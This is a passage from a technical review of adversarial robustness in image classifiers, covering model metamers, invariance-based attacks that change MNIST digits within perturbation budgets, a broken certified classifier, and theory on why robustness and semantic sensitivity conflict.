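| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 96.0% |
| InceptionV3, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 82.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 38.8% |

It is easy for a result to look more like a photograph than like static. In a harder test, workers had to match each result to one of three similar photographs. For the robust ResNet-50, they succeeded 97.1% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

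Nanda and colleagues then added a term to the search that rewarded results for looking different from the target, as measured by LPIPS, an automated estimate of how different two images look to people. This search found mismatched pairs for every network, including the robust ones, and agreement with human perception fell close to zero. Adversarial training makes collisions much harder to find with an unguided search, but they still exist, and an attacker would use a guided one.

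### Model metamers

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations at some layer as a natural image or sound. They started from white noise so that the starting point wouldn't bias the search toward a different object, and accepted a metamer only if its activations matched closely and the network gave it the same label as the original.

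People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers well, but metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks often looked like noise, and recognition fell nearly to chance. The same happened with networks trained without labels, with networks trained on larger datasets, and with two speech networks, for which listeners chose from 793 words.

Adversarial training made late-layer metamers significantly more recognisable in every image network tested, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. These metamers were still much less recognisable than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, a network's robustness did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised its metamers (ρ = 0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily.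 That version blurred its feature maps before shrinking them, which reduces a distortion called aliasing.

The noise-like metamers don't meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an invariance adversarial example, because an oracle would put static in the garbage class, but they are still evidence of what the network ignores. Passing the metamer test doesn't show that a network has the right invariances, because a network that merely copied its input would also pass, and the search doesn't sample all of a network's metamers evenly.

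Most of the mismatch between networks and people seems to be specific to each network. When Feather and colleagues showed one network's metamers to other networks, the others recognised them about as well or as badly as people did. If all networks had the same invariances, they would have recognised one another's metamers easily. Other networks were better at recognising metamers from adversarially trained networks, so the training probably removes some of these network-specific invariances.

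Later work supports this explanation. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) matched each metamer to several networks in turn, which should cancel out the quirks of any single network. Late-layer metamers from groups of convolutional networks stayed recognisable, but those from groups of ordinary transformers did not. The study used other networks to judge whether the metamers were recognisable and did not formally test people.

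Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, compared 15 architecture families, all fitted to predict human brain responses to photographs. On a scale where 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs, a metamer changed the predicted responses by 0.09 on average within the family that produced it and by 0.41 in other families, so even networks fitted to the same brain data differ in which image changes barely affect their output.

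### Why features and decisions can move in opposite directions

An adversarially trained network can be less invariant than an ordinary one in its features but more invariant in its decisions. Suppose an image has a large visible property, a, and a faint pattern, b. An ordinary network computes the score a + 10b, and an adversarially trained one, which relies less on the faint pattern, computes a + 0.1b. Both predict "goose" if the score is positive. The goose image has a = 1, the terrier image has a = −1, and b is 0 in both.

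| Change in b needed to | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| give the terrier the goose's score | 0.2 | 20 |
| flip the goose's label | 0.1 | 10 |

Collisions are harder to produce in the robust network because a faint change in b can no longer have the same effect as a large change in a. For the same reason, the network's label stays constant over a much wider range of b. In both networks, the inputs that share any given score form a line. Along the ordinary network's line, a can reverse completely while b hardly changes, so the visible content changes, whereas along the robust network's line, b changes a lot and a only slightly. Adversarial training has shifted the invariance toward b, which is an improvement as long as b is irrelevant. If a change of 5 in b sometimes alters the correct label, the robust network's label won't change with it, and an attacker limited to perturbations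 of a certain size may be able to exploit that.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training made collisions harder to produce and decisions more stable in ResNet-50. The largest pixel difference between the final image and the target averaged 0.75 after adversarial training, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary network, so it was harder to imitate the target while keeping the old label. Across blends of the starting photograph and two final images, average confidence in the original class was 0.83 with adversarial training and 0.56 without it, even though the robust network was less confident about the original photograph (0.88 against 0.99).

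Many of these blends have no clear correct label, so high confidence is not always a mistake. The increase also did not appear in DeiT-S, a transformer. Its average confidence over the blends fell from 0.68 to 0.59, roughly in line with its lower confidence on the original photographs.

Adversarial training does not directly constrain where the boundaries between classes should lie far from the training images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust ImageNet classifiers on such images. They searched an image generator's outputs for 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust classifiers confidently disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority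 vote of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

The design produces an average near 50%, because whenever two classifiers pick opposite labels, exactly one of them matches the person. But one classifier could still have matched people much more often than the others. In simulations, a classifier that shared people's category boundaries agreed with them at least 85.5% of the time, and none of the four came close. Another 17 robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers were no closer to human judgement than the less robust ones.

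## Can an attacker exploit the invariance of a robust classifier?

An attacker can turn one handwritten digit into another without exceeding the perturbation limit. People then read the new digit, but a classifier trained to resist perturbations of that size usually keeps the old label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed this for several defended networks in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. The same five researchers later extended the attacks (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) and defeated a classifier whose robustness had been mathematically proven.

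The experiments use MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large perturbations. The usual ℓ∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 that researchers use for CIFAR-10.

### Changing a digit within the budget

The attacker wants the smallest change that makes people read a different digit. No formula gives that change, so the attack borrows it from real digits:

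1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits.
2. Make copies of them with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and changes in size of up to 50%. People should still read these copies as the same digits.
3. Find the copy closest to the 8, for example a 3 that lies almost on top of it.
4. Change the 8 towards that copy, within the budget.

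For ℓ0, which counts changed pixels, the attack marks every pixel where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range. It groups the marked pixels into clusters and tries every combination of clusters, because some differences are irrelevant to the digit's identity. An image generator trained on digits then scores how plausibly each result depicts the new digit. In one case, changing an 8 into a 3 required only one of three clusters. Selecting clusters this way halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

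The ℓ∞ attack needs no such selection, because the budget applies to each pixel separately. It moves every pixel towards the target image by up to 0.3 or 0.4. The researchers restricted the targets to digits that gave convincing results, so a 1 always became a 7 or a 4. With a budget of 0.4, black pixels in the new digit's strokes can brighten only to 0.4, and white pixels outside those strokes can darken only to 0.6. The old strokes therefore stay brighter than the new ones, which makes it hard to change how people read the image.

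Neither attack uses the classifier, because the researchers wanted to test many classifiers on one set of images and collecting human labels is expensive. The attacks are slow, taking several minutes per image, and they work only where comparing images pixel by pixel makes sense, as it does for centred digits. Tramèr and colleagues also made 50 examples by hand. One of the researchers altered randomly chosen test images in an editor that enforced the perturbation budget, making whatever changes seemed to turn the digit into another.

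### What people saw

Forty people served as the oracle, and each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered and half from the attacks. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered test images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of people gave the altered image the same new label.

| Attack | Success rate |
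|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.3, editing by hand was barely better than the algorithm, but at 0.4 it changed nearly every digit. For most MNIST digits, the smallest perturbation that changes the digit's meaning probably lies between those budgets. Jacobsen and colleagues also found some pairs of digits easier to attack than others, so a budget that is safe for one pair may be too large for another.

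The automated rates of 55% and 21% are probably too high for a 70% threshold. Jacobsen and colleagues report in the text of their 2019 paper that 48 of the 100 ℓ0 examples and 14 of the 100 ℓ∞ examples met it. Their table lists 55% and 21%, which apparently include every image whose most common label was a new digit. The 2020 paper gives 55 as the number that met the threshold, but those 55, the 34 images that kept their label and the 18 without a consensus add up to 107, and there were only 100 images.

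These rates also limit a perfect classifier's score on the standard robustness test, which counts a correct response to a semantic change as an error. Based on the hand-made examples, a perfect classifier's robust accuracy could be at most about 74% at a budget of 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. Any network that scores much higher must be failing to respond to some semantic changes.

### How often the classifiers agreed with people

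Tramèr and colleagues ran six classifiers on the successful automated examples and counted how often each predicted the new label people had chosen. One was an undefended ResNet-18. Two were adversarially trained with PGD, one against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3 and one against ℓ2 perturbations of 2. The "ℓ0-sparse" defence filters the image with a sparse Fourier transform. ABS (analysis by synthesis) has a generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. The table compares the classifiers' agreement with people to their ordinary robust accuracy, with an ℓ0 budget of 25 pixels.

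| Classifier | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 | Agreement, ℓ0 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0-sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 19% |

Every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one. The two that were most robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3 got none of the successful examples at that budget right. The link between robustness and disagreement with people is weaker for ℓ0, where the ℓ∞-trained network had no robustness but still agreed with people only 56% of the time. Some of these tests use perturbations that a defence wasn't designed for, such as ℓ0 changes against a network trained only for ℓ∞. These tests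 reveal excessive invariance, but they don't contradict any robustness claim made for the defence.

Most classifiers agreed with people less often at a budget of 0.3 than at 0.4, although the larger budget fooled more people. The comparison includes only images that people read as a new digit, and among those, a smaller change is less likely to alter a classifier's prediction.

Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% at a budget of 0.4, but its labels matched people's on only 8% of the successful examples. A simpler classifier from Jacobsen and colleagues shows how this can happen. It turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and the rest black, then classifies the result. If the attacker draws a grey 4 over a white 1 without changing any pixel by more than 0.4, the rounding restores the original 1. It also removes any other perturbation below 0.5 from a black-and-white image, so the classifier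 is robust to these changes but unable to respond to the new digit.

The percentages are based on few images because they count only the successful attacks, of which there were 55 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ∞ at 0.3 and 37 for ℓ∞ at 0.4. The undefended network's 33% is 7 of 21 images, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 55%. Its lead over the two classifiers that scored zero is probably real, but the scores of 5%, 14% and 19% differ by at most three images.

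The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 examples and none of the ℓ∞ examples. ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network did slightly better than that on the ℓ0 examples, at 58% and 56%, and no defended network did worse on the ℓ∞ examples.

Scoring only successful attacks also leaves out the images that people still read as the original digit. The original label is still correct for those images, so a defended classifier might do better on them. The comparison measures how classifiers respond to semantic changes, not which classifier would make fewer mistakes overall.

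### The effect of the training budget

In a more controlled experiment, Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks of one design, varying only the ℓ∞ budget from 0 to 0.4, and tested them on the same invariance examples. Networks trained with larger budgets matched people's labels less often. Agreement also fell on the ℓ0 examples as the budget grew for networks trained against ℓ1 perturbations, while raising that budget from 5 to 15 increased robust accuracy under a 25-pixel attack from 41% to 65%.

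Adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to invariance examples even at perturbation sizes where it gave little robustness to PGD. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% under PGD at 0.3, compared with 92% for one trained at 0.3. But the network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance examples of size 0.3 and 0.4. Even training with budgets below 0.1 made networks somewhat more vulnerable. A defender therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a training budget too small to allow semantic changes.

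The brightness thresholds that Tramèr and Boneh found in adversarially trained MNIST networks may be part of the reason. If a network subtracts 0.2 from every pixel and treats negative results as zero, a new stroke with a brightness of 0.3 keeps only a third of its strength, while the old strokes lose a much smaller share. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

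### Breaking a certified classifier

The certified classifier came from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), whose method trains networks so that a computer can prove their robustness. The method replaces each pixel value with the range it could take under attack, such as 0.1 to 0.9 for a pixel of 0.5 and a budget of 0.4. It then calculates the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer. During training, a second calculation from the last layer back to the first gives tighter limits.

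These ranges give a lower limit on how far the correct digit's score exceeds each of the other nine scores. If all nine limits are above zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. At a budget of 0.4, this check failed on 12.1% to 12.7% of MNIST test images, depending on the training settings, so the classifiers' certified robust accuracy was about 87%.

Tramèr and colleagues tested one of these classifiers on all 100 automated examples with a budget of 0.4, including the unsuccessful ones. Its predictions matched the original labels on 96% of them but matched human labels on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made examples, its predictions matched human labels 12% of the time.

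A program that always returned the original label would have achieved the same agreement. People chose a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so the program would have matched them on the other 63% and 12%. The paper describes 12% as no better than chance, which is about 10% when guessing among ten digits. But this classifier is more useful to an attacker than one that guesses, because the attacker knows which wrong answer it will give.

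The proof itself contains no mistake. It establishes that

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4

where y is the label of the original image. Calling this "robust accuracy" also assumes that the oracle's label stays the same, O(x′) = y. Certificates don't check that assumption, and the human study shows that it is false for most digits at this budget.

The certificate even helps the attacker. If the attacker finds a change within the budget that alters a certified image's true label, the classifier is guaranteed to give the old label, which is now wrong. The attacker doesn't need to see the classifier's weights or query it. The 87% figure should have been a warning, because a perfect classifier could have reached only about 12% at this budget.

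### Training on invariance examples

If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore sensitivity attacks, training on invariance examples under their new labels might teach it to respond to semantic changes. In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) tried this on FaceNet, a network that judges whether two photographs show the same person. Their attack can change a photograph by any amount. It uses an image generator to change a face's apparent gender while keeping FaceNet's features close to the original's. Thirty people judged the results for 1,000 photographs. On average, 69.8% of the attacks produced a real-looking face of the other gender that FaceNet still accepted as the same person.

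Defences against small perturbations did little to stop such attacks. On MNIST, Tang and colleagues tested a detector that flags an image if simplifying it changes the classifier's output too much. At the setting that allowed the fewest false alarms, it flagged 5.0% of unaltered digits, 7.6% of their invariance examples and 73% to 90% of sensitivity examples. Simplifying an image removes faint noise, which invariance examples don't contain.

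After retraining on half of the altered faces, FaceNet correctly classified 55.4% of the other half, compared with 11.0% and 14.0% after adversarial training with FGSM and PGD. But all the test faces came from attacks on the original network, so a new attack on the retrained network might succeed more often.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on both kinds of adversarial example. They used Tramèr's algorithm to make 500 altered MNIST digits, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer as the correct label. They tested the networks on 100 invariance examples made by hand and on 100 test images attacked using PGD with a budget of 0.3.

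| Training | Original images | Under PGD | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Standard, then invariance examples | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training in two stages gained 9 points on invariance examples but lost 37 points under PGD, probably because the second stage undid much of the first. Combining the two gave a better balance, scoring 13 points higher than adversarial training on invariance examples and 10 points lower under PGD. The standard network still scored highest on invariance examples. From these scores, Rauter and colleagues calculate that the combined method gives the highest overall accuracy if invariance examples make up 43% to 90% of attacks.

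Human labels were essential. When the researchers instead kept each starting image's label, the two-stage network's accuracy fell to 17.4% under PGD and 28.0% on invariance examples. Those labels trained it to ignore changes it was supposed to respond to. The standard network's accuracy on original images fell to 7.9%, below chance, so incorrect labels may not have been the only problem with that run.

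The evidence for combined training is still limited to one dataset, one small network and 100 test images of each kind, and the scores fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the combined network reached 87% under PGD and 76% on invariance examples, but choosing the best round by its test scores would exaggerate the benefit. The two goals can also conflict, because adversarial training assigns the original label to everything within the perturbation budget. If an invariance example lies within that budget, the network receives two different labels for the same region.

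*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) proposes a method meant to avoid this contradiction without asking people to label each image. It describes a CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255, while standard adversarial training still teaches the network to call it a frog. Raising the perturbation bound used in training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 81.1% to 64.9%. The proposed method alternates between two kinds of perturbation near the larger bound. For those that probably preserve the label, it trains the network to keep its prediction. For those that may change the label, the target is a blend of the network's predictions for the original image and for a more strongly perturbed one. The method therefore uses the network's own predictions in place of the oracle, and they could be wrong.

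Training on examples may also be hard to scale to more varied images. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier's high-confidence region for one image extended towards nearly any image of another class. They argue that if it extended towards only one other class, extra training on that pair of classes might correct it. With so many classes and images to cover, they expect this approach to be ineffective and perhaps to require too much computation.

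## Is the conflict between sensitivity and invariance unavoidable?

The conflict is unavoidable for defences that only require a constant prediction within some distance of each image, but not for classifiers in general. Tramèr and colleagues show that ordinary distances can't separate nuisance changes from semantic ones, and that finding a distance that can is as hard as solving the classification task. A classifier that agreed with the oracle everywhere would be neither too sensitive nor too invariant. However, standard datasets may not favour such a classifier, because they contain few of the images that would expose excessive invariance.

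### Why no radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input with the same correct label as x is closer to x than every input with a different label:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

Ordinary norms fail this test. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while shifting the 3 sideways by a few pixels changes far more than 20. The shifted 3 is therefore further from the original in ℓ0 distance than the 5 is.

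Suppose the distance is misaligned at some input x. Let x₂ be the closest input with a different label, at distance ε*(x), and let x₁ be an input with the same label as x that is further away. A defender who wants a constant prediction around x has two options:

- If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the ball excludes x₁. The model can be perfectly robust inside the ball and still mislabel x₁, which is a sensitivity error.
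- If the radius is ε*(x) or larger, the ball includes x₂. A model that keeps its prediction throughout the ball must mislabel x₂, which is an invariance error.

Choosing a separate radius for each input doesn't solve this, because the argument already uses the ideal radius for x, but it can prevent the second error. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes a classifier whose robust regions vary in size from point to point and that matches the accuracy of the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for a given data distribution. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires a model to keep its label constant only in the largest ball around each input where a Bayes classifier does so. But computing that ball requires knowing the Bayes classifier, and the model remains unprotected against nuisance changes outside the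 ball.

Too large a radius guarantees an invariance error, but too small a radius only leaves a sensitivity error possible. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the oracle labels numbers above 0 "positive", the ordinary distance is also misaligned: the negative number −0.1 is only 0.4 away from 0.3, while the positive number 5 is 4.7 away. Yet a model with its threshold at 0 is always right. If the training data included every positive number, balls with radii just below ε*(x) would together cover all the positive numbers and nothing else. If the only positive training example is 0.3, its ball ends at 0.6, and the training does not determine how the model labels 5.

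The argument therefore depends on both the distance and gaps in the data. Tramèr and colleagues assume such gaps exist, since people can label many images that would never appear in a dataset.

### Why a better distance is hard to find

One response is to replace the norm with an aligned distance, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

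With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, a classifier could store one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest example. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that the stored 7 is closer than the other nine examples, however unusual the new 7 looks. This nearest-neighbour classifier would make no errors with only ten labelled images.

Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. But this distance only restates the classifier's answers, so a defender would need a perfect classifier before they could use the distance to train a robust one.

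The lemma does not rule out aligned distances, and it has little bearing on approximately aligned ones. Its definition requires alignment for every pair of inputs, a condition that even the one-dimensional example fails. A distance that matched human judgement near most real photographs could greatly improve a defence without meeting that condition.

### Classifiers that make neither error

The oracle makes neither error by definition, so robustness and responsiveness are compatible in principle. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the two properties are separate even for a linear map. The map's largest singular value (the most it can stretch any input change) limits its sensitivity, while its smallest singular value and the directions it erases determine its invariance. A designer can generally change one without changing the other.

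Both errors can also have the same cause. In another version of the concentric-spheres task, Jacobsen and colleagues use a classifier that ignores ten of a point's 500 coordinates. As before, an attacker can cause an invariance error by moving an inner point onto the outer sphere without changing the prediction. The attacker can also cause a sensitivity error by taking a point on the outer sphere and shifting some of its length into the ignored coordinates. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier measures a shorter length and labels it "inner". Including the ten ignored coordinates would fix both errors.

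Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, remove the conflict by redefining adversarial perturbations. They count a perturbation only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the altered input the same label as the original input. They prove that if the reference is a Bayes classifier, minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of this adversarial error produces a classifier with the best possible ordinary accuracy. Under the usual definition, the same result also requires that the reference label almost never changes within the perturbation budget.

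Under the new definition, the model with the correct threshold in the one-dimensional example has no robust error. But this definition, like the "error region" definition, requires the oracle's labels for altered inputs, which are usually missing.

### How an over-robust model can score well

The defended MNIST networks that kept the same prediction when the digit in an image really changed still classified 99% of unaltered test images correctly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this requires a dataset with enough space between classes for an over-robust model to fit it, and with features that predict the label but are harder to change than the true label is.

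Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the two closest images of different digits in MNIST's training set are 0.737 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The smallest distance between classes in CIFAR-10 is 0.212. They also proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of size r. A perturbed input is still at most r from its own class and at least r from every other.

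For MNIST's training images, r is about 0.368, so perfect robust accuracy on them is possible at the usual budget of 0.3, even though changes of that size can turn some digits into others. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and ordinary accuracy need not conflict on these datasets. This is correct for the images in the datasets, but the proof doesn't depend on the oracle's labels in the space between classes, so it applies equally to an over-robust classifier.

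MNIST leaves large parts of the space of possible images empty because its creators centred and straightened the digits, and nearly all the pixels are black or white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite dataset produced this way might not contain their invariance examples. A grey 4 drawn over a white 1 would never appear in the test set, so a network loses no test accuracy by misclassifying it.

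Space between classes explains how a network can fit its training images, but it must also have learned something that works on new ones. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. The true label z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the main features are

x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

There are also many faint, noisy features. The oracle uses only the sign of x₁. In the world at large k is big, for example 100, so x₂ matches the label only 50.5% of the time and is almost useless. Curating the data removes unusual inputs, which the task represents by lowering k to 1 + α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label with probability

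(1 + 1/1.1)/2 ≈ 95.5%

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁, and with it the true label, by changing x₁ by just over 0.5, but cannot reverse the sign of x₂, which is always 1 or −1. The table compares a classifier that uses only x₁ with one that uses only x₂, ignoring the task's small amount of label noise.

| | Uses x₁ | Uses x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on curated data | 100% | 95.5% |
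| Accuracy on uncurated data (k = 100) | 100% | 50.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.99, using original labels | 0% | 95.5% |
| Agreement with the oracle under the worst attack at 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

The classifier that uses x₂ scores higher on the standard robustness test, and adversarial training with this budget would favour it too. With a budget below 0.5, the classifier that uses x₁ would do better.

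Tramèr and colleagues also claim that the most accurate classifier on the curated data relies partly on the faint features, which makes it overly sensitive. That doesn't follow from the task as they define it, because the label noise is independent of all the features, so x₁ alone gives the best possible prediction. The claim is more plausible in a variant they mention, where x₁ is hard for the model to learn.

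MNIST does seem to have features like x₂. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In handwriting generally, this number is probably a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and perturbations of up to 0.4 hardly affect it. The certified network's 87% robust accuracy on test images is stronger evidence. The network must have learned something that generalises to new MNIST digits and withstands changes of 0.4, even though changes of that size can alter which digit people see.

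### Is the accuracy cost of robustness the same conflict?

A larger body of theoretical work concerns how much accuracy on unaltered inputs a classifier must lose to be robust. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, the loss has shrunk over time but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. Some, but not all, of the proposed explanations for this loss involve the conflict between sensitivity and invariance.

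In the earlier example of narrow strips with alternating labels, labelling everything positive gives a lower robust error than labelling every strip correctly. The robustness objective therefore favours the all-positive classifier over the correct one, even though the all-positive classifier makes an invariance error on every negative input.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use this choice between erasing and keeping a region to calculate how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error. In the worst case over a broad family of tasks, some excess remains even when the exact data distribution is known. Its size depends on how smoothly the label probabilities vary and how common ambiguous inputs are. In one typical case, it is proportional to r^(3/4), where r is the attack radius, so halving the radius reduces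 it by about 40%.

They also calculate how much requiring the best possible rate for ordinary error slows the decline of robust error. In a one-dimensional example with n training inputs and a radius of 1/√n, the excess robust error shrinks like n^(−1/3) under this requirement and like n^(−3/8) without it. With a million inputs, the requirement makes the excess robust error about 1.8 times as large, ignoring constants. *A Fundamental Accuracy--Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2024) derives another trade-off that persists with unlimited data and depends on how sharply a predictor's output changes.

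Zhang, Peng and Yang's result partly concerns the same conflict as Tramèr's, because their robust error also counts correct responses to semantic changes as errors, which Suggala's definition would not. Their bound describes the hardest tasks in the family. A classifier can have zero excess error if the classes are far enough apart, as they are in the benchmark datasets.

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that the decision boundary of the best robust classifier lies close to that of the Bayes classifier. For a perturbation budget ε, the distance between them is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. With ε = 0.01 and 784 pixels, ε^(1/(d+2)) is 0.99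 and √ε is 0.1, so the new bound is much more useful for images.

This result limits excessive invariance, because the robust classifier can ignore a semantic change only in the narrow zone between the two boundaries. But the proof assumes that data can occur in every region of the input space. MNIST violates that assumption, and so does the task with x₁ and x₂, where the over-robust classifier's boundary is far from the oracle's. The finite-dataset version of the theorem requires exponentially many examples in the dimension. For 784 pixels and a budget of 0.3, even the most favourable exponent gives more than 10⁶⁰⁰ images, ignoring constants.

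Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to semantic changes. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that training on correctly labelled perturbations can increase ordinary error when data are limited. Suppose a model must learn two weights whose true values are 1 and 0, and training gives the smallest weights that fit the data. Without extra data, both weights are 0. Adding a correctly labelled example that requires the weights to sum to 1 makes both 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the variance of the second input is more than three times that of the first, the overall error rises.

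More data can remove this tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. They also prove that robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data, eliminates the tradeoff in linear regression without label noise. But more data doesn't always make robustness easy to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size, there are families of tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and perfect ordinary accuracy is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

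Research on spurious correlations is closer to Tramèr's explanation. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, as when most photographs of water birds have water in the background. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study linear classifiers with one core feature, which always matches the label, and one spurious feature. They train a classifier, use it to perturb the training data, train a second classifier on the perturbed data, and test both on data without the correlation.

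When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly than the core one, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations made the second classifier less accurate on the new data. With a moderate correlation, ℓ∞ perturbations often made it more accurate. They could also do so with a strong correlation if the core feature separated the classes more clearly. Ordinary adversarial training gave similar results.

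The feature x₂ resembles the harmful case, since it matches the label 95.5% of the time and its two values are twice as far apart as those of x₁. The comparison is loose because Wang, Pan and Wang measure separation relative to noise, and x₁ has none. Their tests also use unaltered inputs from a new distribution, while Tramèr and colleagues let an attacker change the core feature directly. But a classifier that relies on the spurious feature can fail both tests because it may keep its answer when only the core feature changes. So far, Wang, Pan and Wang have confirmed their predictions only on synthetic data with two features.

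## Does excessive invariance appear in natural images, text and graphs?

Excessive invariance appears in natural images, text and graphs, often in models that had no robustness training. Outside MNIST, the best evidence that robustness training makes it worse comes from text. For photographs, researchers have shown that the usual perturbation budget allows some semantic changes, but they have not shown that the best-defended networks ignore those changes.

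### Small objects in photographs

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with two ImageNet photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple (a change of ℓ2 length 19) and a hermit crab with a strawberry (length 22). Random noise of the same length, added to each original photograph, was practically invisible. In a 224-by-224 colour image, noise of length 19 changes each value by only about 0.05, while the pineapple replacement concentrates a change of the same length in one small area. Any ℓ2 budget that allows the noise therefore also allows the pineapple. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, because a small ℓ2 change is enough to cover the object.

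The ℓ∞ norm is no better. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. For CIFAR-10, they cite evidence that perturbations of 25/255 reliably mislead people and that 32/255, a budget some defences have aimed for, is enough to blend one class into another. These are all at least twice the usual 8/255. These examples show that large budgets are unsafe, but not that any particular network fails.

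### What people see in attacked CIFAR-10 images

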